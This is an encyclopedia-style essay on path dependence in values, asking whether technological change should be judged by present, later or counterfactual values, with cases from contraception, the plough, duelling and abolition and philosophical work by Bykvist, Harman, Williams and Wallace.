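# Path dependence in values: whose values should judge the outcome of technological change

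## The question and the standards an outcome can be judged by

Path dependence in values is the idea that what people care about depends on the course their history took and could easily have been different. This makes it hard to judge whether a large technological change was good. New technologies alter how people live and, over a generation or two, what they care about. People looking back on a change therefore judge it by values it helped to form. The people who saw it coming had different values, and people in a history where it never happened would have had different values again. All of them could agree on every fact about the change and still disagree about whether it was an improvement. The problem belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether any of them are true.

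Critics of new technology have often predicted its effects correctly, according to *The doomers were right*, an October 2025 essay by the blogger algon33. The essay revisits examples often used to argue that new warnings deserve little weight because the world thrived despite earlier ones, such as Socrates' fear that books would harm memory and later fears about coffee houses, looms and television. Books did weaken educated people's ability to recite epic poems, and memorising lost much of its prestige. Coffee houses did breed revolutionaries, and machines did put textile workers out of work. Television and the internet, on algon33's account, did destroy people's ability to read complex works. The essay also gives examples beyond technology. Critics of easier divorce expected more divorces and got them. Critics of the game Dungeons & Dragons feared that it would make children comfortable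 with devils, and hardly anyone now objects to a story with a devil or an orc as its hero.

The essay argues that the critics' warnings look like a string of false alarms because later people stopped judging by the critics' values. The ancients, algon33 suggests, would probably find modern lives poor in many ways, since people seldom recite poetry or sing together for entertainment and children do not roam alone. They would also grieve over the casual blasphemy. Most people today know about these changes but do not mind them much, because they no longer share the values that would make them seem serious.

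algon33 acknowledges that critics got many of the details wrong, and that some predicted the end of society when the changes actually led to some rebels and some upheaval. The changes also brought great benefits, perhaps more than anyone expected, and algon33 thinks they were worth it on net. algon33 qualifies that judgment with "in my view", which matters because algon33 grew up after nearly every change on the list.

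The list is weak evidence of how well critics forecast, because it is hand-picked. Someone else could pick failed predictions, such as the many dates set for the Rapture or the claim that gay marriage would lead to legal bestiality. To measure the critics' accuracy, someone would have to collect warnings without knowing how they turned out. Some of the causal claims are also doubtful. A change in marriage law, for example, may be a milestone in a shift of attitudes that was already under way. But the puzzle about values remains, because it requires only a few cases in which critics foresaw an effect, the effect came, and the people who live with it see little to regret, as with books and the decline of memorising.

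The essay was written against using the old warnings to dismiss fears about artificial intelligence (algon33 cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who compared such fears to fears about coffee). But extinction is a different kind of case, because it would leave nobody with changed values to look back on it calmly.

### Values, beliefs and paths

Values are what a person or society cares about for its own sake, not only as a means to something else. Someone who wants a car only to visit a sick parent values the parent, and would give up the car without regret if the parent moved in next door. A path is one possible course of history, including which technologies people adopt, when and how. In *Axiological Futurism*, the philosopher John Danaher (2021) similarly describes a space of possible value systems and many trajectories that a civilisation could take through it.

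Danaher gives many examples of variation in values. Most societies long treated slaves and women as the moral inferiors of property-owning men, but that view declined over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Buddhist communities tend to play down the worth of the individual self and of righteous anger, while Western liberal ones embrace both. Path dependence requires such variation, but the variation does not establish it, because every society might pass through the same stages at different speeds. Path dependence is a claim about how values would have developed if history had gone differently, which is much harder to observe.

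People can change their moral opinions without changing their values. In the discussion under Vladimir Nesov's *Value Deathism* (2010), a short post against making peace with changes in human values, one reader believed that our ancestors, who condemned lending at interest, would change their minds if they could see how well loans work in a modern economy. If that is right, and they condemned interest because they thought it ruined borrowers and did nobody any good, then they and we may care about the same thing, whether people prosper, and differ only in what we know about credit. Similarly, a person who stops wanting to punish witches because they have stopped believing in harmful magic need not have become more merciful.

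One test is whether the ancestor's verdict would change if they knew all the relevant facts and any errors in their reasoning were corrected. If it would, the disagreement was about beliefs, and if they would still condemn the outcome, it was about values. Value drift is a change in values that does not come from better information or better reasoning, and it may make up much of moral history. Our ancestors would surely reject some things in modern life however much they knew.

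The test is hard to apply. A moralist who opposed interest out of obedience to scripture, and valued that obedience for its own sake, would learn nothing relevant from a lecture on mortgages, though evidence about whether God exists might be relevant. People also usually learn what a new way of life is like by living it. A medieval visitor who spent ten years among people with mortgages would learn facts about credit, but would also pick up the neighbours' tastes and habits. If the visitor came home in favour of lending, it would be hard for anyone, including the visitor, to tell how much of the change came from learning and how much from the new tastes and habits.

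### Three standards

Once the factual disagreements are out of the way, there remain at least three sets of values by which to judge an outcome.

The **present-values standard** is to judge the outcome by the values people held before the change. Nesov defends it by arguing that if future agents have different values from ours, nobody will be steering the future by our values, and it will be worse than it could have been. People recognise a sudden change as a loss more easily than a gradual one, which they excuse as business as usual, but Nesov cares about the end result, which is the same in both cases. In his title, he compares people who accept such change to people who persuade themselves that death is a good thing because they cannot see how to avoid it. Whether a change is a loss does not depend on whether anyone can prevent it.

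The **later-values standard** is to judge an outcome by the values of the people who live in it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the economist Robin Hanson, to whom Nesov was replying, come closer to this view than he does. Goertzel observed that human values have always evolved and expected them to keep evolving. Hanson thought it "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to deviate from ours as ours have from our ancestors'. Neither remark quite amounts to this standard, and Hanson concedes something to Nesov with "if not ideal", since one can tolerate a change and still consider it a loss.

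Readers of *Value Deathism* also asked whose values "our values" meant. If the phrase means the values of modern, educated Westerners, those values are recent and have already replaced others, so one more replacement looks ordinary. If it means a core common to all human civilisations so far, such as a dislike of harming those who have just saved your life, there is no precedent for losing it. Another reader's present values included wanting people who have seen the future to make the decisions in it. Someone with that value who applied the present-values standard would defer, at least in part, to later people.

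The **cross-path standard** is to judge an outcome by the values people would have had on other paths. To apply it to books, we would imagine the present-day inhabitants of a world that never adopted books, where educated people still memorize long poems, and ask how they would judge our world. Unlike our ancestors, these people would have had as many centuries as we have had to learn and argue, but they would have spent them differently. The drawback is that they are hypothetical, so we can't ask them.

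A person can face a choice between standards within their own life. Richard Pettigrew, in Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, describes spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might endorse having the child. Emigration raises the same difficulty. The individual case is in one way simpler than a choice that affects later generations, because the person who chooses is also the person who lives with the choice, or at least shares a name and memories with them.

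### A table of ratings

To compare the standards, suppose a society can take any of three paths, leading to outcomes A, B and C. People with four different sets of values rate each outcome out of 10. Assume for now that a 7 means the same whoever gives it.

| Who does the rating | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People with present values | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| People with the values formed on path A | 9 | 4 | 3 |
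| People with the values formed on path B | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| People with the values formed on path C | 1 | 6 | 9 |

B is the best outcome by the society's present values, with C one point lower and A last. But if the society takes path A, its people will rate A at 9 and B at 4. If it takes path C, they will rate C at 9 and A at 1. On every path, people rate their own outcome at 9, higher than the alternatives. The later-values standard therefore gives no guidance before the choice, and anyone who uses it afterwards will approve of whatever happened.

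Ratification means treating an outcome as justified because the people it produced approve of it, or because it survived and won. In the table, people on path A give A a 9, and they may be sincere and well informed. But their rating is no evidence that A was a better choice than B, because the people on path B would have given B a 9 in the same way.

The cross-path standard uses the other entries in each column, such as the 2 and the 1 that A receives from people on paths B and C. These entries can be combined in several ways. Even before they are combined, we can see that people on path B rank the three outcomes in the same order as people do now. Path B strengthens their preferences without changing the order, whereas path A makes the outcome that people now like least their favourite.

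*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) already uses a grid of this kind for individuals. The columns are a person's possible lives, and the rows are the attitudes the person would have in each life towards all of them. In one example, a philosopher must choose between a post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life is chosen, as in the table above. In another, a person wondering whether to marry would come to prefer whichever life they did not choose, because marrying would make them a perfectionist about marriage, while staying single would make them less demanding about it.

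The marriage example shows that self-approval doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone. The invented table has it only because of the numbers chosen for it. Whether real societies are more like the fiddler or the reluctant spouse is an empirical question about how people come to approve of the world that shaped them. People don't always approve of it, and many who have never known a world without nuclear weapons would prefer one.

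Bykvist does not assume at the start that anyone can compare how strongly a person favours life in one world with how strongly the same person would favour it in another. Without a common scale, the three 9s in the table don't show a tie, and only the order within each row is meaningful. The central result, that people on each path put their own outcome first, still holds because it depends only on that order.

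The later-values standard also raises a question about the ratings it leaves out. In later work on stretches of a single life, Bykvist held that how well off a person is at a given time depends only on the person's attitude at that time toward that time. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues against this, using an example from Thomas Nagel. A young person rates an adventurous life at +10 and a quiet one at −5; in old age the same person rates adventure at −3 and quiet at +7. If the person has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age, Bykvist's rule counts the +10 and the +7 and ignores the −5 and the −3.

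For Moreno, how to treat the −5 depends on what it means. It may mean only that the young person would hate to live quietly now, which doesn't conflict with the old person living quietly. It could also mean that the young person already minds that their old age will be quiet. A quiet old age then frustrates that attitude, and Moreno sees no good reason to leave it out. The same distinction applies to societies. Someone may hate the thought of living among screens but be perfectly content for their great-grandchildren to do so. A believer who dreads a godless posterity, however, has an attitude about posterity itself, and a judge who consults only posterity ignores it.

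### Whether there is a moral truth to find

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* says that realists think moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. In the same encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism*, Richard Joyce explains the independence with a diamond. It is made of carbon whatever people think, and everyone could be wrong about that, but its price of $1,000 depends on what people think it is worth. Realists think moral facts are independent of people's opinions in the way the diamond's composition is. Anti-realists may say that moral judgements don't purport to report facts, that they do but are never true, or that moral facts exist but depend on what people think, as the price does. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 62% of the 1,719 philosophers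 who answered the question in 2020 accepted or leaned towards realism, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

Realism does not solve the problem, because people with the values of one path or another would still have to work out the correct ratings for A, B and C. In effect, the realist adds a fifth row to the table, to be used instead of anyone's values, but the row is blank. Joyce points out that realism by itself does not guarantee access to moral facts, and that if those facts are independent of our minds, we could all be mistaken about them. So a path can take people away from the moral truth and leave them content. Nor can a realist infer progress from the fact that values have moved steadily towards our own, since a history that wandered at random would also end at the values of its last observers. And if a path makes any later change of values unlikely, the mistake may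 last.

An anti-realist rejects the fifth row's standard, an independent moral truth, and is left with the other four. This weakens the case for judging by later values as much as it strengthens it, because later people can't be mistaken about such a truth but can't have come closer to it either. They can know better only in the sense of knowing more facts. Anti-realism also doesn't imply that each path is right by its own standards. That is relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to some person or group, which Joyce distinguishes from anti-realism. An anti-realist who detests slavery can go on detesting it in a future where everyone, including the slaves, has come to approve of it, and can try now to prevent that future.

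## How technology changes what people value

People on different paths will judge an outcome differently only if the paths have given them different values. Technology is one thing that could change people's values. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) examined four episodes in which technology seems to have helped change a society's morality. They reject technological determinism, the view that a society's technology settles its culture and norms, and treat technology as one cause among several. A new tool may set off a moral change, or may only make possible a change some people already want.

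When technology changes people's values, the change is path dependent to the extent that they would have ended up with different values had they reached the same technology by another route.

### Problems that existing values cannot settle

A new technology can put people in a situation where their existing values are of little help. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, see this as one of the main ways technology changes values. They draw on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that moral inquiry begins when people feel that something is wrong but can't yet tell what the problem is. People first react without reflection, then try out general values from earlier cases, much as a scientist tests a hypothesis. If those values don't settle the matter, people look for a response that does. When many people arrive at a similar response in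 many similar cases, it can become a new general value.

Sustainability is their example of a new value. Worries about exhausting the land are ancient, and German foresters had the term by 1713. But until the 1960s most people thought of economic and technological development as progress. Then pesticides killed wildlife, there were nuclear accidents, and television showed people the damage. People who valued both prosperity and safety had no settled way to weigh growth now against damage that would last for generations. By 1987, when the United Nations published the Brundtland report on sustainable development, they had a word for what they wanted, and governments around the world adopted it.

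More often, people keep an old value and reinterpret it. When Google introduced Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, in 2013, it promised wearers control over their own data. This didn't help bystanders, who couldn't tell whether the wearer was filming. They began to talk about privacy as being left alone in public, or as choosing what others remember about them. The "right to be forgotten", which the European Union's highest court recognised in 2014, has a similar history. Early internet enthusiasts wanted it to keep everything, until people began to lose jobs over old photographs. This value was not entirely new either, since a British law of 1974 already let some offenders put old convictions behind them.

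Van de Poel and Kudina use the word "value" to cover more than what people care about for its own sake. Dewey thought every end was provisional and also a means to something further, so he didn't sharply distinguish valuing something for its own sake from valuing it as a means. The distinction matters for judging outcomes, though, and the history of sustainability probably includes changes of both kinds. Someone in 1900 who cared about their great-grandchildren, and then learned about climate change, might have come to want sustainability without any change in what they valued for its own sake. Someone who now wants forests to survive even if no human ever benefits may value something new for its own sake.

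Other philosophers describe the same kind of disruption in different terms. Tsjalling Swierstra contrasts the "cold" morality of routines that people take for granted with the "hot" ethics of open debate, which starts when a technology upsets a routine. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, emphasize that people no longer know what is right. One of their cases is brain death. Before mechanical ventilators, breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped at nearly the same time, so nobody had to decide which of them defined death. Ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after brain function had stopped, and doctors had to decide whether such a patient was dead and whether they could take the organs. According to *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a technology's moral effects also depend on the concepts people use to understand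 it, such as "brain death".

In all these cases the technology creates a problem but doesn't determine the answer. A society with ventilators has to decide whether patients whose brains have stopped working are alive, and it could have gone on counting them as alive. This leaves room for path dependence. It should also worry anyone who wants to judge the result, because people use their values to decide whether they have resolved a situation, and van de Poel and Kudina allow those values to change along the way. A person who learns not to mind cameras in restaurants no longer feels uneasy and so can count the situation as resolved, even though nobody has dealt with the original complaint.

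### Acts that become cheaper

Technology can also change the consequences of an act, as contraception did. In the early 1960s, when the contraceptive pill became available, about 30 million people worldwide used some form of contraception, and by the mid-1990s about 900 million did. Unmarried women could have sex with little risk of pregnancy. Hopster and colleagues report that the share of Americans who judged premarital sex "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% by the 2010s.

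The lower risk of pregnancy explains the change in behaviour better than it explains the change in values. Someone who had condemned premarital sex only because it produced children without support could accept it after the pill without changing their values. But people also stopped caring about things that the pill did not make safer. *Future value change* (Hopster 2022) gives the example of bastardy, which was a grave moral matter in England until the early twentieth century and is hardly one at all now. The pill does nothing for a child already born to unmarried parents. Chastity has also lost much of its standing as a virtue in the West.

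Attitudes to homosexuality show how a technology such as contraception can change values beyond the acts it affects. Gay couples had no pregnancies to prevent, but Hopster and colleagues suggest that once heterosexual couples were openly having sex without meaning to reproduce, it became harder to argue that sex is legitimate only where it could produce children. This looks like reflection, since people were removing an inconsistency. But they could also have removed it by rejecting contraception. The Catholic Church is consistent because it condemns both gay sex and artificial contraception.

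The pill itself came out of the moral debate. Margaret Sanger, who founded the American Birth Control League in 1921, wanted women to be able to enjoy sex without risking pregnancy, and in the 1950s her organisation and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick helped to pay for the research behind the pill. Sexual norms among the young had already loosened in the 1920s. Because values were already changing and helped to produce the pill, it is hard to say how much of the later change in values the pill caused.

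Sometimes a technology makes something easier to give up. A person who thinks factory farming is wrong but can't resist meat may stop eating it when a good substitute appears, without changing their values. Hopster and colleagues also describe a deeper effect. People who see no practical alternative to a practice may never ask whether it is wrong, and an affordable alternative can lead them to ask.

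### Groups and norms that prosper

A new tool can change who takes part in a practice, or which norms help a group do well. Duelling may be an example. British gentlemen duelled with swords, which took years of training, until pistols became the usual weapon in the eighteenth century. Merchants and tradesmen could use a pistol without that training. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah has argued that duels lost their prestige when the middle class took them up, and Hopster and colleagues add that the pistol made this possible. The historian Robert Shoemaker disagrees. In London records from 1660–1724 and 1775–1800, he found the great majority of duellists in both periods were gentlemen, although the share of others rose. He thinks men came to admire gentleness and self-control, and that lawsuits and newspaper statements gave them other ways to protect their names. If he is right, changing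 ideas of honour mattered much more than the weapon.

The plough is a much better documented case. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested a hypothesis of the economist Ester Boserup. Ploughing takes upper-body strength to pull the plough or control the animal pulling it, and it is hard to combine with looking after small children, whereas work with a hoe or digging stick is easier to interrupt. On this hypothesis, men in societies that ploughed therefore did more of the fieldwork while women worked in the home, and people came to believe that the home was women's natural place. The hypothesis also holds that this belief survived after most people had left farming.

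To test it, Alesina and colleagues used the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,265 ethnic groups before industrialisation. They matched 7,612 present-day languages to those groups, then used a population map to calculate the share of each country's people whose ancestors had used the plough. They compared this share with the position of women around 2000, controlling for national income and for historical differences in climate, land, livestock, settlement and political organisation. The table shows the estimated difference between a country where everyone's ancestors used the plough and a similar one where nobody's did.

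| Measure | Countries | Average | Difference with full plough ancestry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women in the labour force | 165 | 51% | −12.4 points |
| Firms with a woman among the main owners | 123 | 35% | −15.2 points |
| Seats in parliament held by women | 144 | 12% | −4.8 points |

The estimate for women in parliament is the least secure, because a simple comparison of countries shows no significant relationship with a plough tradition. The relationship becomes significant only when Alesina and colleagues control for income, on the grounds that countries with a plough tradition tend to be richer and richer countries elect more women.

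The causation could also have run the other way, since a society that already kept women at home might have been readier to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues looked at which crops each group's land suited. Wheat, barley and rye gain much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do. Whether a group's land suited one set of crops or the other predicts both whether it adopted the plough and gender norms today. Estimates based on the land agree with the simpler ones. This is persuasive as long as the land did not affect gender norms in some other way, and the researchers controlled for several possibilities, including temperature, rainfall, soil depth and slope.

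They also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who grew up under the same laws and in the same labour markets as their neighbours. Those whose families came from plough cultures held less equal views about gender, and the women among them were less likely to have jobs. So at least part of the effect seems to pass through what parents teach their children.

Later work has mostly supported the finding. Baiardi and Naghi (2024), in *The effect of plough agriculture on gender roles*, repeated the analysis with machine-learning methods and estimated an even larger effect. Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, found that plough ancestry makes no significant difference to men's employment, as expected if the effect is about gender rather than work in general. But Vu also found that groups passed the norms down less strongly if their ancestors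 had lived through unstable climates between 500 and 1900. A likely reason is that custom is a better guide when grandchildren live much as their grandparents did. This pattern was too imprecise to establish in the original immigrant data but emerged in a larger set of surveys.

The effect is moderate. Women's participation in the labour force in 2000 ranged from 16% in Pakistan to over 90% in Burundi, so a difference of 12 points leaves most of the variation to other causes. The plough also can't explain differences within Western Europe, because nearly everyone's ancestors there used it. Hopster and colleagues point out that nobody knows what gender norms were like before the plough. The data therefore show that ploughing and hoeing societies ended up with different norms, but not how much the norms of either changed.

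Even so, the study is some of the best evidence that values are path dependent. People in two countries with the same offices, factories and tractors can still disagree about whether women should work outside the home, partly because their ancestors used different tools. But path dependence also requires that history could easily have gone differently, and the evidence on crops suggests otherwise. If land suited to wheat leads people to plough, people in roughly the same regions would have adopted the plough in most reruns of history, with roughly the same effect on their descendants.

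### Energy and values

The historian Ian Morris makes a much broader claim in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that the way a society captures energy limits how many people can live together and how they can organise themselves, and that societies whose values suit their form of organisation tend to displace the others. Foragers live in small groups with little property, and tend to dislike hierarchy and tolerate a fair amount of violence. Farming societies are larger and depend on heavy labour. Their members mostly accept rank, inequality of wealth and male authority as right and natural, and are somewhat less tolerant of violence than foragers. People in societies that burn fossil fuels tend to favour democracy and equality between the sexes, and to strongly oppose violence. Morris thinks the farmers' values suited life in a farming society, so he does not consider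 them a mistake.

The strongest support for this comes from societies that had no contact with each other. Kings, nobles and forced labour appeared in ancient Egypt, in China and among the Aztecs, and the Aztecs cannot have copied them from the other two. There is no such evidence for the fossil-fuel age, because industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and spread from there along with British and later American power. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also ran on coal and oil, and their rulers had little regard for democracy. Morris can answer that both regimes lost out to liberal ones, but two cases are weak evidence for a general law.

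In a reply in the same book, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes the values people hold from the values they ought to hold. Morris explains at most why people hold the values they do. She also argues that values could not serve their social function if the people who held them saw them as Morris does. A peasant who respects his lord's authority thinks the lord has a right to rule. If he came to think only that obedience is useful to agriculture, he would have much less reason to obey when it was against his interests. Korsgaard also considers the possibility that people have some ability to recognise what is really valuable, but that their social arrangements often distort it. In that case, the hierarchies of the farming age might have been a distortion, however well they worked.

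Morris could still be right about what causes people's values, since people can be mistaken about why they hold them. But even if he is, the fact that a value suits an economy is no reason to think it correct, so someone who judges an outcome by that value can't defend the judgment by pointing to the fit.

### Whether slavery could have survived

The abolition of slavery is a good test of how much chance matters, because most people today regard it as a clear moral advance and can hardly imagine it not happening. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that it might not have happened. Slavery had existed in many civilisations for thousands of years and was still profitable when Britain banned the slave trade in 1807. The campaign against it grew from a small number of activists, many of them Quakers. MacAskill draws on the historian Christopher Leslie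 Brown, who traces the success of British abolitionism to the crisis over American independence. Britons and Americans accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing slavery became a way to show moral worth. If the quarrel had gone differently, the movement might have stayed small.

Other historians look for deeper causes. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean plantations were in decline and its industrialists wanted free trade. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament acted against it, which is a serious problem for Williams's explanation. Thomas Haskell proposed a link between capitalism and abolition that could hold even if slavery was profitable. He argued that long-distance trade taught people to think about the remote consequences of their actions, and so to feel responsible for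 suffering far away. The Netherlands is one difficulty for this argument. It had traded across the world for centuries, but it never had a mass antislavery movement like Britain's, and it freed the enslaved people in its Caribbean colonies only in 1863.

Hopster and colleagues cite the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who stresses that wage labour offered a workable alternative to slavery. Reformers could then present abolition as a practical policy, not only a moral wish. This better explains why abolition became feasible than why so many people demanded it.

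Many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, as MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), so the number of countries that abolished it overstates how many reached that conclusion independently. France comes closer to an independent case. It abolished slavery in 1794, after enslaved people had risen up in what is now Haiti. Napoleon restored it in 1802, and it lasted in the French colonies until 1848. The uprising counts against the idea that abolition depended entirely on a few British campaigners, because enslaved people everywhere had reasons to resist. Napoleon's decision shows that a government could also undo abolition.

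Industrial economies could also use forced labour, as Germany and the Soviet Union did in the twentieth century. The evidence is good support for the view that abolition could have come much later or left large exceptions. It is weaker support for the view that slavery might have remained legal and respectable across the industrial world until today, because every other source of opposition would also have had to fail. MacAskill's argument requires only a substantial chance of that outcome.

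### Three explanations of modern agreement

Values in much of the world have become more liberal over the past two centuries. Surveys suggest that as countries industrialise, their people become more secular, and later put more weight on self-expression and less on survival. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed strange two hundred years ago. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill offer three explanations for this trend besides the possibility that people have been getting wiser.

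One explanation for the spread of liberal values is chance, which means that other values could have spread instead. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they might be more authoritarian. A second explanation is that liberal and egalitarian values suit industrial and post-industrial economies, perhaps because societies that hold them grow richer. A third is pressure to conform, since countries that share their neighbours' values find it easier to trade with them and to avoid war. Such pressure can eventually change what people believe as well as what they profess. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after pressure from the United States government and a revelation reported by the church's president. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

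Pressure to conform can explain why values spread, but not which ones. A victorious Germany would also have pressed its neighbours to conform. So we still need one of the other two explanations, chance or economic fit, to account for the values people now share. Those two are hard to tell apart, because industry and liberal ideas reached most countries from the same few places. Japan, for instance, had industrialised under authoritarian governments before its defeat in 1945, and became a liberal democracy during an American occupation. That counts a little in favour of chance, though anyone who favours economic fit can say that industry would have liberalised Japan in time.

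The explanations also lead to different expectations. If liberal values depend on economies that need educated and mobile workers, those values might weaken in an economy where AI did most of the work. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that none of the three explanations gives us reason to expect moral progress to continue.

### How many possible judges there are

If technology largely determines values, people who reach the same technology by different routes would have much the same values. In the example with outcomes A, B and C, people on any two paths that ended in the same kind of economy would give almost the same ratings. Asking the people on path B to rate path A would add little, and their agreement would not be independent support, because the same kind of economy would have produced both sets of values. Only people with a different technology, such as the inhabitants of a world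 without books, would be likely to disagree.

If chance strongly affects which values people adopt as a technology spreads, the same technology could lead to many different sets of values, and whether we judge its outcome to be good may depend on which set we use. The evidence is mixed, which suggests that chance matters more for some values than for others. Hereditary rule has declined in almost every country that industrialized, while views about women's work still differ among industrial countries.

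The more chance shapes a society's values, the more we need a way to decide which people with other possible values to take seriously as judges of the outcome. In his work on the space of possible value systems, Danaher sets aside a world where the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Hopster proposes a test for future values that could also be applied to histories that never happened. A change in values is a realistic possibility if nothing we know rules it out and something positive supports it, such as a mechanism that would bring it about or a historical precedent. The knee-scratching world has neither, but an industrial society that accepts slavery has at least partial precedents. Its free citizens might well think abolition was one of the things that went wrong in our society.

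## Why people approve of the world that shaped them

The free citizens of a slaveholding industrial society might approve of it for much the same reasons that most of us approve of ours. Some of those reasons could have little to do with how good either society is. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined how people come to approve of their own past choices. It is easier to see in these cases what later approval depends on.

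One evening Harman was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. People often reason like this, and often reason well. Someone choosing between a highly paid job with eighty-hour weeks and a modest one that leaves time for their family may decide by imagining which choice they would later be glad they made.

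But suppose a couple has a deaf baby, and a cochlear implant would let him hear well enough to grow up in the hearing world. If his parents refuse it, he will probably become a happy deaf man whose friends, interests and strengths owe a good deal to his deafness. They will love him as he is and will not wish he had become a completely different person, and he probably won't wish it either. So they will be glad they refused, and by the reasoning that kept Harman at her desk, they should refuse. A fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby can argue the same way. If she conceives now, she will love her child and will not wish she had waited, because then that child would not exist.

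Harman thinks that the girl should wait and that the parents should choose the implant. Few people would dispute her view of the girl. Her view of the parents depends on the claim that deafness limits a life more than deaf culture enriches it, which some deaf advocates reject. But her objection to the parents' reasoning depends only on the weaker claim that they are not obliged to refuse the implant just because they would later be glad they had.

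The people in these cases are reasonable to be glad of how things turned out. Harman sets aside examples where the later gladness is plainly unreasonable, such as a drug that would make people delighted with terrible decisions. The young mother is not mistaken to be glad of her child, and she has not talked herself into liking something merely because she can't escape it.

### Love and character

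The reasoning seems to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, you should prefer something now if you have good reason to think that you will later reasonably prefer it, and that you will not by then be worse informed or a worse judge of value.

A parallel principle for beliefs is more plausible. If you know that you will reasonably be 80% confident tomorrow that a bridge is safe, and that you will have at least as much evidence then as you have today, you have good reason to be 80% confident now. You can treat your later self as an expert because beliefs are supposed to be true, and whether the bridge is safe does not depend on how you change by tomorrow.

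Preferences are different, because what it is reasonable to prefer can depend on whom you love. At thirty, the mother has good reason to prefer the history that contains her son, because she loves him, but she had no such reason at fourteen, before he existed. She can now admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still not wish that she had. Likewise, the parents love their baby but don't yet love the deaf man he may become. So a later preference can be reasonable without giving anyone a reason to act on it beforehand. Harman therefore rejects Reflection for Desires, and with it the idea that reasonable people always prefer what is better.

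A change in character can have the same effect as love. In another of Harman's examples, a person who is a little lazy and likes to challenge authority thinks of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. The army would make them tougher and more respectful, and would make them value both traits, so they would be glad they joined. To many people this seems a decent reason to join, but Harman thinks it is no better than the girl's. Of Harman's examples, this one is the closest to a change in a society's values, because the recruit would approve of the army by standards acquired there.

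A more obvious problem with Harman's cases is that the same reasoning supports both conceiving now and waiting. If the girl waits, she will have a different child in her twenties, whom Harman calls Tommy, and she will be just as glad to have him. The ratings table had this problem too, because people on every path ranked their own outcome first.

Harman thinks the contradiction shows that the girl's reasoning fails but doesn't explain why. People who expect to be happy with either choice often say that they can't go wrong, so the girl could instead draw two weaker conclusions, that it would be reasonable to conceive now and that it would be reasonable to wait. These are compatible, but the first is still false, because her life would go so much better if she waited. The reasoning fails because her future preference will come from a love she does not yet have.

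She also can't break the tie by asking which choice would leave her gladder. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and a career and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off. If Mary stops at four, she will be mildly glad that she was sensible, but if she has the fifth, she will find the thought of that child's not existing unbearable. The worse choice produces the stronger approval because people rarely feel as strongly about prudence as about their children. A society could likewise choose the worse path if it chose by how strongly the people each path produced would approve of it. In the extreme case, it would choose a path that produced people designed to approve.

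This doesn't undermine Harman's reasoning about spending the evening working on her paper instead of seeing a film. She would be glad she had worked because finishing the paper mattered more, which was also why she should work. Later gladness is a good sign that the choice was right when it responds to reasons that already applied at the time, but a poor one when it comes from love for someone the choice brought into existence or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

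### Gauguin and regret

Bernard Williams thought that a later outcome could sometimes justify the choice that led to it. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who is reasonably happy with his family but leaves them in serious hardship to paint on a South Sea island. Gauguin cannot know in advance whether he has the talent to become a great painter. Williams thought only success could justify the decision, so Gauguin has grounds for thinking he was right to go if he becomes a great painter, but not if he turns out to lack great talent. If an injury on the voyage stops him from ever painting again, he will never find out whether he was right.

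The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that Williams meant rational, not moral, justification here. He allowed that even a successful Gauguin might have no justification that his family would have to accept.

R. Jay Wallace replied to Williams in his book *The View from Here* (2013). On Wallace's reading, Williams's argument has two steps. First, Gauguin's painting gives his life its meaning, so he can't wish on balance that he had stayed at home. Second, because he can't regret the decision, it was justified. *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace 2016) accepts something like the first step and rejects the second. Wallace holds that the young mother cannot regret having conceived at fourteen, but that it was still the wrong decision.

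Thomas Nagel gives a simpler example in his review of the book in the London Review of Books. A friend promises to drive you to the airport and doesn't turn up. You miss your flight, which crashes and kills everyone on board. You can hardly regret that your friend broke the promise, but he still should have kept it.

Other philosophers doubt that Williams took Gauguin's inability to regret his decision to justify it, as Wallace thinks he did. In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016), Wallace discusses Carla Bagnoli's suggestion that, for Williams, Gauguin need not regret leaving because his artistic projects gave him good enough reasons to go. Wallace asks what, other than Gauguin's inability to regret the decision, could justify it once it has succeeded. The difference matters because justifying Gauguin by his inability to regret leaving is ratification on the scale of one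 life. If he had good reasons at the time, his justification does not depend on his later approval.

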